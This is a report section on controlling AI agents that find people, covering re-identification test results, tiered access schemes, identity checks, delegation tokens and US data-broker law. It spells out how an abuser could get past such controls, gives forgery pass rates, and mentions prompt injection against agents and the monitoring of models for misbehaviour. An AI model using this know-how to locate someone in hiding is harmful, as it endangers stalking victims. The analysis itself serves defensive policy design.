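Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both score zero, so a test that graded only their answers would rate them equally safe. But Gemini retrieved the person's name more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra did. Across all the models, 37% of the responses that withheld a name came after a search had returned it. In one run, the agent made eight searches, two of which included the person's real name. It received eight pages that named the person and returned an empty list of candidates.

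Of the model responses that withheld a person's name, 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions where the fellow had worked. Anyone could paste that description into a search engine, and a filter that removed only names and street addresses would not block it.

Whether a withheld name stays secret depends on who operates the search tool. In a consumer chatbot, the provider can hide the search results from the user. In Wen and Li's set-up, the model wrote the queries, and the researchers' software sent them to a commercial search service and returned the results to the model. A developer who builds an agent this way has the results on their own computer, even if the model withholds the name in its final answer.

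### Restricting retrieval as well as answers

Wen and Li conclude that evaluations of an agent's privacy protections must examine what it retrieves as well as what it answers. The same reasoning applies to designing a restriction. A provider could check results before they reach the model and, for an ordinary account, remove the home addresses of private people. For the process server's account, it could let through only the address of the person named in his summons. If the model never receives an address, the former partner can't get it by asking a follow-up question. The provider would still need to check answers, because the model may know some names from its training.

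The hard part would be deciding which results to remove. A plumber who works from home publishes his home address so that customers can find it, and a filter that treats it as private would make the agent worse at an ordinary task. Wen and Li did not test a filter on search results, so their work does not show how many useful pages one would remove or how many addresses it would miss.

Developers can monitor an agent's steps closely, but this takes a lot of compute. OpenAI monitors every GPT-6 Astra session in which the model uses tools to catch misbehaviour by the model, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Developers could use a similar monitor to detect signs that a user is trying to locate somebody. In its safety tests for agents, OpenAI also now grades the model's actions along with its final response.

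All this assumes that a provider runs the agent. If the former partner runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 himself, only the search company and the sites that hold the records can still refuse his requests, and neither can see the conversation that shows what he wants.

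## How proposals sort users and capabilities into tiers

A provider can give the process server an address and withhold it from the former partner only if their accounts are already in different access tiers. Most published proposals for tiers concern biological weapons, hacking or AI capability in general. They explain how to sort users, but some of their rules work badly when applied to finding people.

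### Vetting users

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes know-your-customer checks so that AI companies can stop terrorists from using models to make weapons without shutting out scientists. A virologist would get the restricted capabilities once the company had verified her. Safeguards would stay on for new anonymous accounts but could come off for enterprise customers. The company could cut off anyone who tried to get around the safeguards until they passed another identity check.

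Revoking access works best against someone who needs many answers, as a person trying to make a pathogen probably would, because the provider can stop them partway. It works less well against someone looking for a former partner, who needs only one address. Enterprise status is also a poor sign of safety in people-finding, because a customer's employees can search for their own reasons. Requiring it would also exclude private individuals, such as a brother looking for a sibling.

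To run such a scheme, a company needs an access review to decide which uses to allow and whom to admit. The company first lists acceptable uses, and applicants submit a statement of their intended use, much as university scientists submit plans for hazardous experiments to a committee. The company then examines each applicant's identity documents and earlier queries, and checks whether the applicant appears on lists of known terrorists or in news reports of crime. After admitting someone, it compares their queries with their stated purpose. It also watches for the warning signs that banks look for, such as a sudden rise in activity or a change in who owns the account.

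A people-finding service that capped the number of searches per account could expect some users to open several accounts. Some US bank customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and lawmakers eventually made the splitting a crime.

The company also needs a technical way to separate vetted users from everyone else. It can build one version of a model without the dangerous capability and give vetted users a separate connection to the full version. Or it can give everyone the same model and check permissions only when a request involves that capability.

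Building a separate version of a model makes some sense for virology, where a developer can try to filter specialist knowledge out of the training data. It makes little sense for people-finding, because an agent finds people by searching, reading and comparing, and a model that couldn't do those things would be useless for most other work. A permission check when the agent looks for a private person's address would not affect its other tasks.

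### Sorting whole systems

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers small teaching models, which anyone could download and use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" covers systems for research and product development, with identity checks and usage logging that become stricter as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, through a controlled service that logs their activity.

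A regulator or standards body would rate each system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. Each scale gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

T_C is the tier based on capability alone, T_A on autonomy, T_D on field of use, and T_S on purpose and safety. The highest of the four applies, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational.

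A further rule limits how widely a system may spread. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). Then:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

B is the broadest access the regulator permits. It narrows or stays the same as capability, autonomy or consequence increases, and widens or stays the same as the evidence of safety improves. Toh and Jain give no values for B and describe their curves as illustrative.

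These rules can be too loose or too strict for people-finding. Toh and Jain's examples of high-consequence fields include defence, aviation and financial markets, but not locating people. An open-weight model below the frontier could therefore stay widely available even if it matched the best models in Wen and Li's tests at re-identification. If regulators added people-finding to the list, almost every chatbot with web search might fall into the top tier, and the public would lose access to these chatbots even for recipes and homework.

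The process server and the former partner would also be using the same system, so its tier would be the same for both. For people-finding, a tier has to apply to a particular user's search as well as to the model.

### What companies offer now

As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to offer a tier in which a verified user can have an agent find a private person. Some have tiers for other work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three for security professionals, and OpenAI has its own, called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also says users may have to prove their identity when they access certain capabilities, so part of what a tier for finding people would need already exists.

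Smaller companies already sell AI people search. Whitebridge's *AI People Search* lets visitors search by full name or social media profile, and the company advertises more than 78,000 registered users and 2.6 million people searched. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026) compared three specialised services with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that searched the web. One of the three, the recruiting platform Juicebox, has access to more than 800 million professional profiles.

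Microsoft's Face API, a face analysis service that other organisations build into their own software, comes closest to a verified tier. Customers can detect or blur faces without registering, but they must apply to match one face with another or run a face search.

Microsoft accepts only organisations that work directly with its account teams. It rejects applications sent from personal email addresses and usually answers within 5 to 10 business days. Each applicant chooses a purpose from a list and may use the service only for that purpose.

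The permitted uses depend on the kind of customer. Microsoft allows companies to use face identification to admit staff to a building, personalise shared screens, catch banned users who sign up again, or search film archives. Public bodies may also use it to identify missing people, crime victims and the dead, to respond to life-threatening emergencies, and to help prosecute or defend an adult suspect who is already under arrest. Microsoft bars state and local police in the US from using the service, and bars police everywhere from using body cameras to identify passers-by in real time.

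None of the three people in the example would get access. Serving court papers isn't on the list, and the brother would have to persuade a public body to look for his sister as a missing person. An approved customer couldn't search the web for her either, because the service compares a face only with those the customer has enrolled. Microsoft avoids having to distinguish the brother from the former partner by not serving private individuals.

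Microsoft was already selling face recognition when it introduced these rules. It gave existing customers a year to apply for access, and from 30 June 2023 it cut off those it had not approved.

### What a tier can depend on

These schemes base access mainly on who is asking. A people-finding service can also base it on whom the user wants to find, how many people they are looking for, what the answer reveals, and whether a human reviews the search.

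Searching for oneself is harmless if the user really is that person. It is also useful, because people can't ask a website to remove their address until they know it is there. A public figure's job and office are usually safe to give out, and Google Cloud relied on a similar distinction when it limited face search to celebrities. Private people need more protection, and some, such as children and people with court orders against a violent partner, need special protection.

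If the agent told the former partner that the woman was on a list of protected people, he would learn that she had sought protection, and perhaps that the service knew where she was. The agent would therefore have to give him the same answer it gives when it finds nobody.

A provider can't sort re-identification requests by target at the start. When someone pastes in an anonymous forum post, the provider doesn't know whether a celebrity or a woman in hiding wrote it, and finding out would require the re-identification it wants to restrict. It has to base its decision on the user, the purpose and the text.

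The number of people matters because agents have made large searches cheap. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) tested an agent on data about people's movements. The agent found the right person in 72% of the cases where the data allowed an unambiguous identification. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, and an operator could run many at once.

Caps on searches are fairly easy to build. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, lists rate limits for less trusted users among the controls that already exist. A cap could stop someone from unmasking every member of a support forum, but it wouldn't protect the woman in the example, because her former partner is looking for only one person.

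A service can also vary how much it reveals: it might give only a city, forward a message, or give a street address. To protect bystanders, it might return only the names that a model is confident about, but accuracy at a given confidence label varies between models. In Wen and Li's tests, 97% of the names that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with "very high" confidence were right, compared with 44% of those it gave with "high" confidence. For six other configurations, the gap between the two labels was only 7 to 22 percentage points. A service that returned every "high" answer would often name the wrong person with Gemini but would do reasonably well with those six.

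A human reviewer could catch some of these mistakes, though there is little evidence for this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in the field. Researchers proposed it in five of the nine areas the review covers but fully validated it in none.

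In one small experiment that the review discusses, ten professional threat hunters, who look for signs of hacking, believed fake threat reports as often as real ones. Reviewing a request for an address is a different task, but a well-forged court document can be similarly hard to detect. The review recommends ethics boards like those that approve research on human subjects, with closer oversight of searches that could intrude more on privacy.

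### An illustrative design

The design below is this report's own and combines these variables to show what they can and can't do. No provider uses it, and nobody has tested it.

| Tier | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Work contact details for people in public roles; records about themselves, once they prove who they are |
| Relay | Individuals with a verified identity | A message passed on under the sender's real name, with no address and no word on whether the agent found anyone |
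| Address | Licensed professionals with a case reference | The current address of the one person named in the case |
| Supervised | Approved organisations | Bulk searches and re-identification, after a human reviewer approves the purpose and scope |

The process server enters his licence number and the case reference from the summons. If both are valid and the woman is the person named in the case, the agent looks for her address and gives it to him.

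The brother verifies his identity and writes a letter. The agent finds a way to reach his sister, and the service forwards the letter without telling him where it went. She can reply or ignore it.

The former partner can also write a letter, and he may tell the service that he is the woman's brother. The lie helps him little, because the letter arrives under his own name and she knows who he is.

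A letter can still do harm, because it tells her that he is looking for her and may contain a threat. She could block him in advance, but only if she knew the service existed, and he could ask a friend to write instead. The relay is also hard on the brother, because if he hears nothing, he can't tell whether his sister refused, died, or never got the letter because the agent found someone with the same name.

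The former partner could also exploit the address tier, though more slowly, by suing the woman over a real or invented loan and hiring the process server himself. The licence and the case reference would both be genuine. Even if the process server never told him the address, it might appear in the papers that confirm delivery.

The open tier has weaknesses too. If the woman is a nurse and her hospital publishes a staff list, the service might treat her job as a public role, and her former partner could look up where she works and wait outside at the end of her shift. He could also pose as her and ask for her own records, since he may have copies of her documents from when they lived together. The service could mail a code to the address it found and show nothing until the user entered the code. But if the records still listed the home they once shared, he might receive it.

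The design also turns away people with good reasons to search. A woman who has fled an abusive partner may want to know whether he has moved to her new town. As a verified individual, she could only send him a message, which she probably wants to avoid. A tenant who sues her landlord without a lawyer would also be turned away, because she has a case reference but no licence. The provider could make exceptions for both, but the abusive partner could then try to get access by posing as a victim or a tenant.

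### Who decides who may search

By default, the company that runs the service sets these tiers. Microsoft, for example, grants access to face identification at its "sole discretion" and offers a feedback form to customers whose use isn't on its list of approved uses.

Shevlane accepts that structured access, as he first describes it, could be criticised for centralising power in AI developers, who may have a commercial interest in their decisions and may not have to answer for them. He replies that a government could decide who gets which capability, much as it bans shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent civil society body could set the standards. He also suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to make consistent decisions about access. Consistency could help with people-finding, because a stalker can otherwise try one provider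 after another until one grants access.

Shevlane also questions whether open access would spread power more evenly. Drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he distinguishes the freedom to use a technology from power over how others use it. If anyone can run a face search, everyone gains the freedom to search but no say in who may search for them. This argument is strong for people-finding because the woman in the example would gain far more from a say in who can look her up than from the freedom to look up strangers.

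Shevlane is less convincing when he compares AI to handcuffs. Giving everyone handcuffs would not give them the power to make arrests, because the law gives that power to police officers. He thinks many AI tools would similarly favour people who already have authority, money and data. But a face search needs no legal authority, and a protester can use one to identify a police officer.

Tiers could take that ability away from protesters and leave it with the state. Microsoft approves more uses for public bodies than for companies, although it excludes US police. The illustrative design also gives the public less access, since it provides addresses to licensed professionals and only a relay to everyone else.

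Government rules would not necessarily correct this, because governments also search for people. Shevlane notes that a developer could deny its tools to a repressive government, but it would struggle to do so if that government also wrote its access rules. Some government rules may also be secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about access to advanced models are moving out of open politics and into national security. It cites a US executive order under which the government would get an exclusive preview of certain models. The preview is nominally voluntary, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

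Toh and Jain propose that regulators run the tiers from the start. They concede that restricting the most capable systems would still concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that regulators would have to coordinate across borders. Unless some outside body runs the tiers, a process server who is denied access by a company may be able to appeal only to that company.

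## Checking who the user is

A service that gives addresses to licensed process servers must verify that the person signing up is the one named on the licence. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is meant to do this. Banks have long run such checks, so there are detailed standards for them and some measurements of how often they fail.

### The steps of a check

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies and other organisations, cover the steps for checking an individual's identity.

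The process server first gives his name, date of birth and an address, and photographs his driving licence. Software looks for signs of tampering and compares the printed text with the data in the barcode. The provider then checks his details against the issuing authority's records, or against another source that draws on them. This can expose a forgery that looks perfect, because the authority has no matching record. NIST also requires a search of death records, which helps catch people using a dead relative's papers.

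An applicant may present someone else's genuine licence, so he also takes a live picture of his face. Software compares it with the portrait on the licence, and a liveness test checks for signs that the camera is pointed at a photo, a mask or a screen. NIST wants the matching software to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons and to reject the right person no more than once in 100. It wants liveness tests to miss fewer than 7% of attempts to fool them.

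NIST does not accept answers to personal questions as proof of identity. This protects people hiding from a former partner, because the partner probably knows details such as their mother's maiden name and every address the couple shared.

Next, the provider can screen the applicant's name and date of birth against sanctions lists, which name people and companies that it is illegal to do business with. These lists may include a terrorist or an arms dealer, but probably not a violent former partner. Court records of protective orders would be more relevant, though many victims never seek an order.

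NIST's rules cover only individual people, so a provider needs a separate procedure for a law firm or a charity. The provider can look the organisation up in a company register, ask the licensing body whether a licence is current, and call a published number to confirm that the applicant works there. Without that call, a stranger could sign up as an employee of a real firm.

Finally, the provider links the result of the check to an account. It registers a login method and sends a notice to an address it has already confirmed, with instructions for anyone who did not apply. This gives people a chance to object if someone else has used their identity documents.

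### Identity assurance levels

NIST defines three levels of identity assurance, based on how confident a provider can be that applicants are who they claim to be. The level depends partly on the quality of the evidence. A mobile phone account can count as "fair" evidence. "Strong" evidence carries a photo or other biometric and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also carries a digital signature that a computer can verify.

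| Level | Evidence | Proof that it belongs to the applicant | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One item of any grade | A code sent to a confirmed address, a login to a related account, or a face comparison | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities |
| 2 | One superior item, two strong items, or one strong and one fair | Similar methods under stricter rules, for every item if the check is remote | Stolen documents, basic forgeries, targeted impersonation |
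| 3 | Same as level 2 | A supervised session on site, where a trained agent also collects a biometric sample | Advanced forgeries, more elaborate deception |

Level 1 looks too weak for a service that gives out addresses, because an applicant could pass with just a phone account and a texted code. Level 3 would shut out people who can't travel to an office. Level 2 is a reasonable compromise, but it lets an applicant prove that a licence is his by returning a code posted to his address. NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept such codes, which matters for this kind of service.

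A former partner who has a woman's old licence and still receives her post could pass as her. A live face comparison would probably stop him, so a service that shows people their own records should require one.

### Why a hardware key protects the account better

The identity check may happen only once, but the user logs in many times afterwards. Anyone who can log in as the process server gets his access.

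A thief can set up a fake login page and collect the password that the process server types into it. A one-time code from the process server's phone adds less protection than it seems to, because the fake page can pass the code to the real site while it is still valid. In its companion guideline on authentication, NIST does not count any method that relies on typing in a code as resistant to phishing.

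A hardware key is a small device that holds secret keys and uses them to answer a site's challenge without revealing them. Under WebAuthn, the standard these devices commonly use, each secret key is tied to a site's domain name. A fake page has a different domain, so the device can't give it an answer that the real site would accept. This protects the process server even if he doesn't notice that the page is fake. But he can still lend the hardware key to a friend or sell access to the account.

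### What the check establishes

A successful check gives the provider a name and good reason to believe that the person with that name opened the account. NIST's guidelines do not cover whether someone is suitable for a service.

The former partner can therefore pass the check under his own name, even while claiming to be the woman's brother, because a driving licence doesn't list siblings. The check hinders him only if he impersonates a specific person, such as a licensed process server or the woman herself, because he then needs that person's papers and face.

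He might still want a forged document, because a false name would leave the police without a lead and remove much of the deterrent.

### How often forgeries pass

In a 2025 test for the US Department of Homeland Security, seven commercial systems examined genuine licences from Maryland and California, along with forgeries that the department's investigators helped supply. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's threshold. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries.

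The threshold was not demanding. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* puts it at 10%, the highest error rate NIST permits. Microblink, a vendor that took part, reports that its system accepted 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. A provider can therefore accept more than ten times as many forgeries with one supplier as with another.

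Liveness tests also varied widely in effectiveness. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 systems from the same programme. Six were active, meaning they ask the user to do something, such as turn their head. Three of those stopped enough attacks to meet the threshold, but only one of the 12 passive systems did, and it let through 1.7% of attacks. Matching a selfie to a document was easier, and 10 of 16 systems met the thresholds.

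Biometric Update doesn't report whether AI produced any of the forgeries. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) tested detectors on synthetic identity cards that were new to them. Even the best publicly available models missed more than 25% of the cards. This suggests that detectors may work poorly on new kinds of forgery, but it doesn't measure how many forgeries get past commercial services, which use their own software and can also check official records.

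Vendors report far better results. Entrust's *Detecting fraud in the age of AI* (2025) says the company's system accepted none of 835,834 forged documents from a public collection. Entrust ran the test itself, and developers can use a public collection to tune their detectors, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would detect new kinds of forgery.

Making a convincing image of an identity document has become easy. AI or Not's *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026) reports that 69 of 75 attempts got past the safety filters of commercial image generators, and that 5 of the 16 models tested produced high-fidelity documents. AI or Not, which sells a detector, did not test whether the images would pass a working identity check.

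Forgers did not need AI to cause harm, however. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, a 2026 paper, finds that underground sellers appear to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing. In February 2026 the operator of OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of false documents, pleaded guilty in New York. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, says that customers generated at least 10,000 of these pictures and that the pictures let people get around know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

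A provider can rely less on pictures by checking digital signatures. Someone who can fake a perfect picture of a passport still can't forge the issuing government's signature on the data in the passport's chip.

### Honest people turned away

A stricter check also rejects more honest applicants. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply to a people-finding service, and 1% of them intend harm. The check stops 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else.

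| | Intend harm | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Rejected | 800 | 4,950 |
| Approved | 200 | 94,050 |

The service approves 200 people who intend harm, about 0.2% of everyone it approves. It also turns away 4,950 honest people, about six for each dangerous person it turns away.

That ratio depends heavily on how rare dangerous applicants are. Let b be the share of applicants who intend harm, s the share of those whom the check stops, and r the share of honest applicants it rejects. Then:

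Honest people rejected per dangerous person stopped = (1 − b)r / (bs)

If only one applicant in 1,000 intended harm, the same check would turn away about 62 honest people for each dangerous one it stopped.

The 5% rejection rate is plausible. Microblink's system rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, and Idemia's liveness system, one of the better ones, rejected 4.8% of genuine users. If the errors were independent, a service that used both would reject about 7.8% of honest applicants at the first attempt. Some would get through on a second try.

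Assuming that the check stops 80% of dangerous users is much too generous for people-finding. An identity check stops people who use false papers, appear on a list, or give up when asked for identification, and the former partner may do none of these. If the check stopped only 20% of dangerous users, 800 would get in, and about 25 honest people would lose access for each dangerous one stopped. Dangerous users would make up 0.8% of approved accounts, only slightly below the 1% with no check.

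A provider also shouldn't treat a rejection as evidence of fraud. In the original example, 86% of rejected applicants are honest. Biometric Update reports that US government researchers have criticised the assumption that rejected applicants are fraudsters. It also reports that an earlier study found equitable results across racial and ethnic groups in only two of five commercial services. NIST requires that face matching perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population.

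Some honest people will fail an identity check because they lack documents. A woman who fled her home, for example, may have left her passport behind. NIST recommends that trained staff, called trusted referees, handle such cases, and it lets an acquaintance who has passed a check vouch for an applicant. A service for finding people would have to be careful about accepting such vouching, since a violent man may also have a friend who will vouch for him.

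### When an agent acts for the user

A check by an AI company covers the user's account with that company. If the process server's agent then asks a data broker for an address, the broker may see only an automated request.

Agents often log in as the user. In Biometric Update's *A world of powerful AI Agents needs new identity framework*, Peter Horadan, the head of the identity company Vouched, objects that this teaches people to hand their passwords to software. The service also can't tell whether the person or the agent took an action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens (digital passes) that name both the user and the agent.

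*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with three tokens. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one service through an account at another.

The user first logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token with information about the user. The user then registers the agent, which gets its own token. This second token identifies that particular agent and can also describe its abilities and limits. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

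The process server's delegation token might allow his agent to look up one person's current address, for one court case, until Friday. The broker would check the signatures and the expiry date, then release only that record. It could also report the request to a logging address named in the token.

South and colleagues argue that the permission should be written as precise, machine-readable rules about which records the agent may open. An instruction in ordinary language, such as "use this only for the court case", leaves too much to the model's interpretation. If a malicious web page tricks the agent, a precise rule at the broker still stops the agent from opening other people's records.

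The scheme is harder to apply when one agent passes part of a task to another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, the permission system that OpenID Connect is built on, assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to a single program. There is no standard format yet for recording a longer chain of delegation. A broker that receives a request from the third agent in a chain may be unable to trace it back to the process server.

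A delegated token also proves only what the first identity check established. The former partner can sign a valid token for his own agent. The broker could then check his name against a list of people the woman has asked it to block, but the token would not show his motive.

Even so, tokens could help identify people who run open-weight models on their own computers, whom AI companies can't check. South and colleagues intend their scheme to work for agents run this way as well as for hosted ones. If a broker demanded a token, a man running a model at home would have to identify himself too, though he could search sites that don't require one instead.

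Some services only need to know that a human is behind an agent. Proof of personhood lets someone show this without giving a name. Systems that also limit each person to one credential can stop someone from opening hundreds of accounts, which would make caps on bulk searches harder to evade. But with an anonymous credential, the service would have no name to give the police if they later needed one.

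### The cost of storing identity documents

Every check creates records that somebody can steal. In September 2026 the identity verification company IDScan confirmed a breach after criminals offered scans of driving licences for sale. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans for sale*, reports that the company didn't say how many people the breach affected. IDScan also instructed search engines not to list its notice. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach*, reports a higher number of scans on offer.

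A company can also lose documents through a vendor. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. According to The Record, a vendor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord identified the vendor as 5CA, a customer service company.

Breaches of uploaded identity documents are a particular problem for a people-finding service, because a driving licence often shows its holder's home address. A woman who uploads her licence to see which of her records are online creates another copy of the address she wants to hide.

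A provider can limit the damage by deleting the scan of the user's identity document once the check is over. The minimum account record that NIST requires includes the type of document, its issuer and the methods used to check it, but no copy of the document. However, a provider that has deleted the scan can't re-examine it if it later suspects a forgery.

With digital credentials, a service can check facts about a user without collecting an identity document. An issuer signs a set of facts about a person, who stores them on a phone and shows only the ones a service needs. In one common method, the issuer computes a scrambled code for each fact and signs the list of codes. The holder reveals one fact, and the service checks that it produces a code on the signed list. The service can learn nothing useful about the remaining facts from the other codes.

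The process server could then prove that he holds a current licence without showing his date of birth or home address. The brother could reveal only his name, which is all he needs to give to have a letter forwarded. South and colleagues add that such credentials can make it harder to track people across services, because users don't have to log in through one central provider each time.

If a service learns only that a user is a licensed process server, it can't tell the police which one misused an address. The licensing body could solve this by giving each member a number that only it can link to a name. The police could then ask the licensing body who held the number, and a thief who broke into the service would get numbers instead of identity documents. The service would also need to learn quickly when the body withdrew a licence. South and colleagues note that existing login systems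 already have well-tested ways to revoke access, while credentials would need more work to do the same at scale.

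## Checking why the user wants to find someone

A process server's licence doesn't show that he needs a particular person's address for a case. US companies that sell personal records have faced this problem for decades, and two federal laws limit some of their sales to customers with a permissible purpose.

### The purposes US law accepts

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers consumer reports, such as credit histories. The purposes it permits, listed in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, include lending, insurance, hiring, child support and business transactions that the person started. A company may also supply a report if a court orders it or the person gives written instructions. The list doesn't include serving a summons or looking for a lost sister.

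Under the FCRA, a seller may supply a report if it has "reason to believe" the customer has a listed purpose. The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* require customers to identify themselves, certify their purposes and promise not to use the reports for anything else. The seller must make "a reasonable effort" to verify a new customer's identity and intended uses. But the certification can be general, so one statement at sign-up can cover thousands of later searches.

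The rule for hiring is stricter. An employer must normally tell applicants that it may obtain a report on them, and get their written permission first. This works because applicants want the job and the employer can easily ask them. A process server can't ask someone for permission to find them if he doesn't know where they are.

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA) covers personal information in state motor vehicle records, including names, addresses and photographs. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Release and Use of Certain Personal Information* (2023) lists 14 permitted uses. One is court proceedings, which expressly includes serving papers and investigating "in anticipation of litigation". Licensed private investigators may also obtain records, but only for a use on the list. If the brother hired an investigator, a family reunion would still not be a permitted use.

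The DPPA makes it illegal to lie to obtain a record. If someone knowingly obtains a record for an improper purpose, the person it is about can sue, and the court may award damages of at least $2,500. A company that resells the information must log who received it and for what permitted purpose, and keep the log for five years. The Act doesn't expressly require the company to verify that purpose.

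Both laws protect only certain kinds of record. The DPPA covers the woman's address in her driving licence record, but not the same address in a property register.

### Where the purpose is only a claim

People-search sites sell addresses to anyone with a payment card, but some companies sell only to businesses and professionals they have vetted. ChoicePoint, one of the largest US data brokers in the 2000s, had more than 50,000 business customers. It publicly claimed that every customer completed "a rigorous credentialing process" and that it did not distribute information to the general public.

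Suppose the process server uses a restricted database that includes motor vehicle records. His search might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Evidence of his purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Application | He gives his name and licence, and certifies that he serves court papers | His licence, and anything else the seller asks for |
| Search | He enters the woman's name and picks "service of process" from a list | Only his claim |
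| Result | The database returns her address | Only his claim |
| Record | The seller stores his name and stated purpose for five years | Only his claim, unless somebody compares it with court records |

A seller could test many of these claims by asking for a case number at each search and looking it up, but neither law expressly requires that. This check also wouldn't work for every lawful search, because a lawyer investigating before filing a lawsuit has no case number yet. The former partner could claim to be preparing a lawsuit too.

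### ChoicePoint's false businesses

ChoicePoint's vetting fell far short of its public claims. In 2006 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had approved customers who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses. Some applicants had used public fax machines to send forms for several supposedly separate companies. As early as 2001, ChoicePoint had received subpoenas alerting it to fraud, but according to the FTC it still didn't tighten its approvals or monitor its customers.

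The failure exposed the financial records of more than 163,000 people. In 2009 the FTC said it had led to at least 800 identity thefts, about one for every 200 people exposed. ChoicePoint settled without admitting the allegations. It paid a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million in consumer redress, a total of about $92 for each person exposed.

The settlement required ChoicePoint to verify the identity of businesses that applied for consumer reports, visit some of their premises, and audit how customers used the reports. The company also had to hire an independent security auditor every two years until 2026.

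A site visit would probably have caught a business whose office was a mail drop. It would not expose an employee of a real debt collection firm who looks up his former wife, although an audit of his searches might. A people-finding service also can't use site visits for private individuals such as the brother, who have no business premises to inspect.

### How Hieu Minh Ngo resold his access

Hieu Minh Ngo ran websites from his home in Vietnam that sold Americans' personal data to criminals. He got some of it by posing as a private investigator. According to a court document describing his guilty plea, reported by Insurance Journal (2014), he signed up with Court Ventures, a US records company, under the name of a Singapore firm called SG Investigators. This let him search a database belonging to another company, US Info Search.

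Experian, one of the largest US credit reporting companies, bought Court Ventures in March 2012 and acquired Ngo as a customer. According to Krebs on Security (2014), he kept his access for almost ten months after the purchase and paid by regular wire transfers from a bank in Singapore. Privacy International's *Experian sells personal information to hacker posing as a private investigator* recounts that Experian later acknowledged to a Senate committee that its due diligence had failed, and said it had learned of the problem from the Secret Service.

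US Info Search's chief executive told Reuters that his company had supplied the data to Experian, which sold it to customers "they approved and monitored". US Info Search owned the records but relied on another company to vet customers, and Experian had inherited a customer whom Court Ventures had approved. The FCRA's duty to verify applies to new customers, and an inherited one may not count as new. An AI company that bought records for its agent would be in a similar position to Court Ventures, because the broker would rely on the AI company to vet the agent's users.

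The scale of the case is easy to overstate. Privacy International writes that Ngo is believed to have stolen information on nearly 200 million people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Vietnamese National Sentenced to 13 Years in Prison* says he offered access to the data of 200 million people. The department's indictment announcement, *Vietnamese National Charged in Widespread International Scheme*, alleges a scheme to steal and sell the data of "hundreds of thousands".

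The confirmed harm was still large. More than 1,300 customers made over three million queries through Ngo's websites. The US tax authority confirmed that criminals had filed $65 million in false tax returns in the names of 13,673 people whose data he sold. Ngo made nearly $2 million, and a federal judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison. He had also hacked into a New Jersey business, so his earnings and sentence did not come only from the Court Ventures account.

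The 1,300 customers matter most for access controls because no records company had vetted them. Court Ventures had vetted one person, badly, and he gave them access.

### The sale of Amy Boyer's workplace address

Liam Youens, a young man in New Hampshire, was obsessed with Amy Boyer, a former schoolmate he barely knew. In 1999 he bought information about her from Docusearch, an investigation service that took orders through its website. Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, later sued, so *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2002) gives an unusually full account of a stalker's purchases.

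| Date of order, 1999 | What Youens wanted | Fee | What Docusearch did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Date of birth | $20 | Sent the birth dates of several other Amy Boyers |
| 30 July | Social Security number | $45 | Sent it on 2 August |
| 3 August | Workplace | $109 | Failed to find it and refunded the fee |
| 20 August | Workplace, second request | $109 | Sent the address on 8 September |
| 6 September | Home address | $30 | Sent it the next day |

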